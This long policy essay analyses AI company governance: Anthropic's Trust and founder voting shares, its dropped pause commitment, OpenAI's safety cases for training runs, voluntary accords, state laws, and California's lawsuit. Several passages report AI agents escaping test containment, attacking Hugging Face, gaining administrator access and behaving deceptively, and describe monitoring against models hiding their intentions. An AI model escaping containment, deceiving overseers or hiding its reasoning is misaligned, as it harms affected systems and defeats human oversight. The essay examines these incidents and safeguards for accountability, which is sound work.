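Cuéllar's move also shows a gap in the rule that trustees have no financial stake. A trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has something to gain from good relations with its executives. There is no evidence that this influenced Cuéllar, and it would be odd to ban someone so experienced from ever working there. A waiting period of a year or two before a trustee could join the company would reduce the problem. Some governments require this when officials leave for companies they have regulated.

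### Who can change the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. The trustees can agree changes with the board or the other shareholders. In a 2023 announcement, Anthropic also described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power. Anthropic did not give the percentages there, so readers couldn't tell how many investors it would take to weaken the Trust.

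Anthropic's listing documents gave the founders a special share of their own, called Class F, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares the company issues. Founder LLC holds the share, and each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders can therefore decide any ordinary shareholder vote. Together the seven own about 10 per cent of Anthropic, and Amodei owns about 2 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

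thezvi concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders can hold Class E shares, which carry votes on certain special matters, roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Anthropic has thus given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff improvised in 2023. They might use it to protect the Trust from the founders, or to help the founders remove it.

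### Seven seats on Anthropic's board

Several accounts of the listing say that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The detailed terms reported by La Nación are more complicated:

| Seats | Who fills them | Who can block the choice or removal |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The Trust | Nobody |
| Three | Other shareholders, with 50.1 per cent of the votes held by the founders | Nobody |
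| One | The Trust nominates the director | The board's nominating committee |

The founders are expected to control the nominating committee. If the Trust's three directors voted to replace Amodei and the three elected by shareholders voted to keep him, the seventh director would decide. The Trust couldn't replace that director without the committee's consent. Gadinis therefore warns that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

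Stock exchange rules normally require listed companies to have independent directors on the nominating committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The nominating committee limits the Trust's apparent control of the board, and Anthropic has used the exemption to give a seat on it to Daniela Amodei, its co-founder and president and Dario Amodei's sister.

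This arrangement could still be good for safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it wasn't developing AI safely, and with 50.1 per cent of the votes they can ignore investors who want a faster launch. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the seven founders have stayed together for more than five years, and that sharing power among them leaves the chief executive with less. But the same seven people run the company, so they can't be an independent check on it. If the founders and the Trust agree to put safety first, investors can't stop them, but the founders have the stronger position in any disagreement with the Trust.

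The balance of power should shift after most of the founders leave and their special share expires. The Trust will keep its power to elect directors, and the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so investors would need several annual elections to take over the seats open to them. Staggered terms have become less common at large American companies because they make boards less responsive to shareholders, but that is part of their appeal to Anthropic.

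The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of dozens of medicines, which is relevant experience for judging safety evidence. Neither has Kolter's background in AI research, so they may depend more on Anthropic's staff to explain worrying test results.

### Founder control at Google and Meta

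Google and Meta have no trust or foundation that can replace their directors. Their safety staff answer to ordinary managers, who answer to a chief executive and a board. The founders can outvote the other shareholders in electing that board because they hold shares with ten votes each, while ordinary voting shares carry one. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold such shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds them in Meta. If a founder owned 10 of every 100 shares and the rest carried one vote each, he would have 100 votes against everyone else's 90.

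The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, and had told staff that year that the talks had ended without one. When Google moved DeepMind's AI responsibility team into its global affairs organisation in 2026, staff who objected could complain to their managers, but no outside body had a duty to hear them.

Founder control can protect safety work from investors by letting a founder delay a model without anyone else's permission, but it also lets a founder resist investors who want more caution. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. Meta had spent years pushing back against activist shareholders who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings. Anthropic's founders have similar control over ordinary shareholder votes,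 but they don't choose the directors elected by the Trust.

### Whether these bodies can hold a company to its purpose

The case for trusts and foundations is that a company will sometimes have to choose between safety and money, and directors who answer only to shareholders will tend to choose money because shareholders can remove them. People with no shares and a duty to the company's purpose are more likely to choose safety. If these people can replace directors or halt releases, executives will anticipate their objections and take fewer risks. The company should then keep to its purpose better than one without a trust or foundation.

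Few critics deny that safety and profit can conflict, but people without shares may not choose safety either. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told La Nación that people in Silicon Valley often believe whatever they are doing is good for humanity. A trustee who shares that belief may see no conflict between the company's purpose and a risky launch. Boards, trusts and foundations with power over safety therefore need some members who disagree with the executives about AI, which is hard to guarantee when members choose their own successors in consultation with the company.

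The more serious difficulty is that executives may not believe the body would use its power. They have reason to believe it only if the body would be better off acting than backing down, even after staff, investors and partners have responded. OpenAI's board did not meet this condition in 2023. If the staff had stayed after Altman's dismissal, the directors could have hired a chief executive they trusted, but nearly everyone threatened to leave. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology, so the staff could have continued the same work there, outside the nonprofit's control, leaving the directors with an almost empty company.

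Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School warn that people appointed to guard a company's mission may harm its investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted, according to Fortune. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. The next year, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that continued the sales, which left the independent board with less influence there than before it acted. Fried argues that OpenAI's restructuring doesn't solve the underlying problem.

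Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried clients and investors in 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at his company. That is probably true of a sudden dismissal, which the Trust has no power to carry out. Because the Trust can't act alone, it is less likely to cause a crisis, but it is also less of a threat to executives.

Anthropic's commitments to business partners could also make the Trust's power hard to use. The company owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Spread evenly, that would be $45 billion to $64 billion a year, more than the company's $35 billion in revenue over the 12 months to September 2026. If new directors stopped Anthropic from releasing models for two years, it would still have to pay. It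 could do so for a while, because it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and raised more than $100 billion in November. But those reserves belong to shareholders who invested in a fast-growing company, and thousands of employees now own shares that would lose value with each month of delay.

The objection is strongest when a board dismisses a popular chief executive. Employees may threaten to resign over that, but few would do so because a committee held back one model for six weeks. A body is therefore more likely to survive halting a release than dismissing a chief executive. OpenAI's safety committee has written authority to halt releases, which Anthropic's Trust lacks. A body can also prepare better than OpenAI's directors did in 2023. It can record executives' misleading statements as they happen, choose a successor in advance, and give staff specific reasons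 on the day it acts. Reports from embedded evaluators could help, because employees might trust them more than the board's own account.

Staff won't always side with the chief executive. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter are a minority, but if OpenAI's safety committee halted a dangerous model and published its reasons, they would probably defend the committee.

OpenAI's governance could next be tested when the company sells shares to the public, which The Paypers expects as early as 2027. OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval to create a new class of shares that can vote on directors. Investors may ask for such votes in return for paying a higher price, and the Foundation would profit from that price because it owns about a quarter of the company.

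## What makes a written safety promise hold

Directors and trustees who want to hold executives to a safety promise need to know how easily the company can take it back. A credible commitment is a promise that its maker can't drop when it becomes inconvenient, or would be worse off for dropping. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why people make such commitments. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has more reason to believe it will fight. Similarly, if an AI company can't easily abandon its safety rules, its staff and competitors have more reason to believe it will follow them.

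Four questions help to judge how credible a promise is:

1. Who can change it?
2. What would it cost them to change or break it?
3. Who would notice a breach?
4. Who can enforce it?

Suppose a company called Alder AI promises to test every new model for 30 days before release. Its chief executive could make the promise in an interview, or Alder could write it into a policy or a contract with a bank that buys its models. A statute could also require the testing.

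| Form | Who can change it | Cost of dropping it | Who would notice a breach | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Whoever made it | Bad publicity | Anyone, if the wording is precise and the facts are public | Usually nobody |
| Company policy | Executives, sometimes with the board | Bad publicity and unhappy staff | Employees, and outsiders if the company publishes enough | The company itself |
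| Contract | Both parties together | Damages or a court order | The other party | The other party, in court |
| Statute | The legislature | Fines or a court order | A regulator, if it gets the information | A public authority |

A year later, a competitor is about to release something better, and Alder wants to launch after 20 days. If the promise was only a remark in an interview, the chief executive can say that circumstances have changed. If it is in a policy, she has to amend the policy, and some of her staff may object. If it is in a contract with the bank, the bank could sue Alder for breaking it. If it is in a statute, Alder would have to wait, break the law or persuade the legislature to change it.

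The contract is weaker than it looks because the bank may want the new model as badly as Alder does and agree to waive the last ten days. The people the model might harm are not parties to the contract, so they can't object. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general is stronger in this respect, since he represents the public.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of how long a company policy lasts. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set out the protections each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which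 required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it scaled faster than it could follow the safety procedures.

Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now has separate sections for industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety goals, and reports on the risks of its models. It also has rules for outside review of those reports and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

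Suppose tests show that a new Claude model needs better protection against theft than Anthropic can provide, while a competitor has a model of similar ability. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have to stop training more powerful models until it could provide that protection. Under the new policy, it could continue, and readers would have to rely on its risk report to learn about the danger.

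Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It had also hoped that the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but this had not happened. In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (quoted in Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*).

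Even if a competitor is more careless, a pause by Anthropic makes the world less safe only if it raises the competitor's risk by more than it lowers Anthropic's own. If Anthropic's next model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the competitor's has a 4 per cent chance, the pause would have to push the competitor's risk above 5 per cent. That could happen, for example because nobody is left at the frontier to develop better safeguards, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that it would.

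Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In a personal post called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might remove key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the employee conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", making commitments it couldn't later undo.

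Anthropic didn't break its safety policy by revising it, because the policy allowed revisions. But this means the promise to pause was never a credible commitment, since Anthropic could drop it exactly when keeping it would be expensive. Under earlier versions, the board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and no outsider could enforce the old wording. Competition was also foreseeable, since Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023.

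The promise still had some effect while it lasted. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and those laws are still in force or pending even though Anthropic changed its mind.

A condition about a significant lead is also hard for outsiders to check. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (September 2026), thezvi judged that Anthropic had a clear edge among the most capable models and suggested that it hold back new ones until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. But a competitor might have had a better unreleased model. Anthropic has to estimate what its competitors have, and it can keep that estimate private.

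### OpenAI's clause about competitors

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own rules depend on competitors' behaviour. Under the first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

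OpenAI set four conditions for relaxing a rule. It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public acknowledgement helps outsiders most, because they would otherwise have to infer the change from system cards.

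OpenAI's reason resembles Anthropic's. If anyone can already use a competitor's model to plan a cyberattack, withholding a similar model prevents less harm. But two similar models can do more damage than one, since they may have different weaknesses and reach different people.

A clause like this also becomes easier to use as the number of competitors grows. If each of five competitors independently has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model without good safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 41 per cent. The most careless developer could therefore loosen the rules for the others. OpenAI's fourth condition limits this by preventing the company from lowering its safeguards to the careless developer's level.

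A policy that is easy to rewrite can also help safety, because the company can strengthen it quickly. OpenAI tightened its research security within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of its safety rules. A legislature would have needed much longer. A rule that let the company tighten safeguards immediately but required outside approval to loosen them would keep this advantage.

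### Safety cases before training

A safety case is an evidence-based argument, a method OpenAI wants to borrow from older industries. It is normally about whether a system is safe enough to deploy, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). OpenAI's guidelines, published on 28 September 2026, apply the idea earlier, to reinforcement learning runs. They don't cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

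Under these guidelines, a team has to argue that a training run is safe before starting or continuing it. The argument covers the training itself, how the model is contained and live monitoring. For example, the team should fix training tasks that a model can win by cheating, and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because a model that gets higher scores for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions.

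The most detailed account of the approval procedure is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. It works roughly like this:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
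5. During the run, the system automatically pauses training if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
6. If staff discover something that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole, they start a prepared plan for pausing all the affected runs.

The veto is a real change in authority because the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. If OpenAI applies the rule as written, its head of safety can stop a training run even if the chief scientist wants to continue. She still reports to research executives, who can put pressure on her, but their approval isn't enough to start the run. The rule doesn't let her veto a release.

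Three vetoes offer less protection here than three independent ones would, because all three reviewers are senior leaders in a company that needs new models and may share the same blind spots. If they judged independently and each had an even chance of blocking a dangerous run, the run would have only a one in eight chance of going ahead. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, to avoid concentrating them at one level of management.

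The automatic pause addresses the failure David Robinson described, in which an alarm went off and staff took two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. But it depends on setting the right deadline for acknowledging an alert, and someone could still acknowledge an alert and then misjudge it.

卜 adds that the leader of a training run is responsible for its safety case and incident response, and that this counts in performance reviews. This gives the leader a personal reason to take safety seriously, but also to classify an incident as minor. thezvi wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, which would leave less discretion over how to classify incidents.

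OpenAI wants auditors to have enough access to check the safety cases, and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to be able to read them. It also wants to keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do. It wants to publish its conclusions after investigating a serious incident, so outsiders would learn most about the system after it had failed.

On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said that the responsible approach was to train frontier models with no live internet access, and that it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. These measures are specific enough for an embedded evaluator to check. But they are still company policy, because OpenAI wrote the requirements, expects them to change and supplies the people who enforce them.

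### Scores for the promises of 2023

Companies have often made governments safety promises that were not legally binding. In July and September 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures using a detailed guide based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

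Wang and colleagues could score only public information, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The study is better evidence about whether outsiders would notice a broken promise. For 11 of the 16 companies, outsiders had no information that would let them confirm the promise on weight security. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

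OpenAI's high score also shows that disclosure is weak evidence of how a company will later behave, because a company can publish more than its competitors about how it tests its models and still fail to contain one of them.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". He also said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

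Breaches of the accord may be easier to detect than breaches of the 2023 commitments, because an auditor can see records that the public can't. How much easier depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor is allowed to publish. A signatory can still leave without paying a fine, and a later president may lose interest in the accord.

One advantage of a joint promise over a single company's is that each company has less reason to fear that the others will overtake it. Being overtaken was Anthropic's main worry about pausing alone. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

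Competition law limits such agreements, because a court may treat competing companies that agree to release products more slowly as a cartel. This is partly why thezvi asked Anthropic to hold models back quietly instead of announcing a commitment. A law that required every company to wait would avoid the problem, because the companies would not be acting on an agreement among themselves.

### What the law adds

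California's Senate Bill 53 gives a company's own policy some legal force. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not mislead the public about whether they do. New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and also requires these developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act directly requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models and to report serious incidents.

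| Law | Date | Trigger | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations in training and over $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
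| European Union, AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | A presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations in training | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois has a law on audits, the kind of check that California's legislators dropped from their bill.

The penalties differ so much that they could change a company's decision. Suppose Alder has an annual turnover of $20 billion and would gain $200 million by skipping a promised test and launching a month early. California's maximum fine for one violation would still leave Alder $199 million ahead. The EU could fine it up to $600 million, so Alder would expect to profit only if it thought the chance of that fine was less than one in three. A real company would also consider lawsuits and lost customers, and a regulator might find many violations in one launch.

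Another weakness of California's law is that, although it makes secret breaches harder, a company can change the framework it has to follow. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Alder couldn't ignore its promise of 30 days' testing, but it could shorten that to 20 days and explain why.

Companies have also kept their stricter promises separate from the documents they write for regulators. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework and has a separate compliance framework for the California law. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, but its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. This separation lets a company promise more than the law demands, but breaking the extra promises may not breach the duty to follow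 the published framework.

The legal document's coverage can also be narrow. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out processes for assessing and reducing risk. OpenAI applies these to the models it has released, and it applies them to some models in internal use only for the risk that those models get around human oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models in a test, so lawyers could argue about whether the processes covered those models.

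Neither California's law nor New York's sets a minimum safety staff, budget or share of compute. California requires a framework to describe internal governance practices, but a company can meet that duty with a central safety team, specialists in every product group, or an arrangement it changes each year. It could close a safety team without breaking the law, as long as it still did the work its framework promised.

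The EU comes closer to regulating resources. Companies can sign its code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign agree to assign responsibility for serious risks and give the people responsible appropriate staff, money, information and compute. But the code doesn't set minimum amounts or require any particular team. A regulator could ask why a company had halved its biological testing staff, but would have to show that the remaining staff were too few for the job.

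A statute can also be enforced only if someone discovers the breach. California's law helps by protecting some employees who report dangers, but only the attorney general can sue for its civil penalties. An attorney general with few technical staff may have to rely on what the company chooses to hand over.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, it was the first state lawsuit specifically over the alleged cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

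The suit names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board committee is supposed to protect the public from unsafe models. Bonta had allowed OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier on terms that gave him regular meetings with its leaders.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that neither of the state's two legal claims is directly under Senate Bill 53. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.

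The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory pouring smoke over a town. California argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on computers connected to the internet, and that this potential harm outweighs the tests' social value. The state has used nuisance law against a dangerous product before, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes. But that paint was already on the walls, whereas much of the danger in the OpenAI case comes from tests the company might run in future.

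California Attorney General Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knew its models were skilled hackers and could behave deceptively. He says OpenAI left out or removed safeguards when it experimented with the models, so public safety depended on the test environment and the monitoring. According to the complaint, both were flawed, and in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Meanwhile, Bonta says, the company assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

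Removing safeguards proves little by itself, because researchers who want to know whether a model can break into a network have to test it without the filter that makes it refuse. The state's case is much stronger if it can show that OpenAI saw warnings and carried on. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. That is evidence of poor monitoring, but not of a decision to ignore a warning.

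The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and a company that looks harder will find more incidents. In one of the most serious incidents in the complaint, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

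Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Jan Leike and Robinson wrote similar criticisms after they resigned. This allegation is the hardest to prove, but the state may not need to prove it. A court could compare OpenAI's statements about monitoring with its records and decide that the statements were misleading.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its new framework for identifying when agents act against instructions. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot", according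 to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

Anthropic's models also breached real systems during tests, so OpenAI is right that it is not the only company with this problem. This helps OpenAI answer the charge of unusual recklessness, but a court could still find that it misled the public about its own monitoring. The improvements since July matter most to the remedy, because a judge has less reason to order changes a company has already made.

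The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Pusateri described its efforts as extensive and transparent. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI has published a lot about the Hugging Face attack, so both descriptions could be accurate if it has released much less about the other incidents.

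California wants a court order that makes OpenAI change how it develops and tests models. It also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000. But it could count misleading statements, or the people who received them. In an earlier case under California's consumer protection laws, Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million over its marketing of pelvic implants, because the courts counted about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

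A few weeks earlier, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approved its safeguards. thezvi reports that some observers doubted the request on free speech grounds. OpenAI responded that it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It later gave California much the same answer.

If California wins its claim about misleading statements, every published safety promise will carry more legal risk, even one that a company calls voluntary. A company could respond by keeping its promises more carefully, or by making fewer and vaguer ones. "We take monitoring seriously" is much harder to disprove than "we investigate every serious alarm within 30 minutes". Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, so they can't stay silent altogether, but it leaves them considerable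 freedom over how specific to be.

A court order or settlement could also be more specific than any of the statutes. In 2019, Facebook settled a federal privacy case by agreeing to pay $5 billion, create an independent privacy committee on its board and appoint compliance officers. A similar settlement with OpenAI could require a named safety officer, a minimum amount of monitoring or an outside auditor. OpenAI could not remove those requirements in its next reorganisation without going back to the court or the state.
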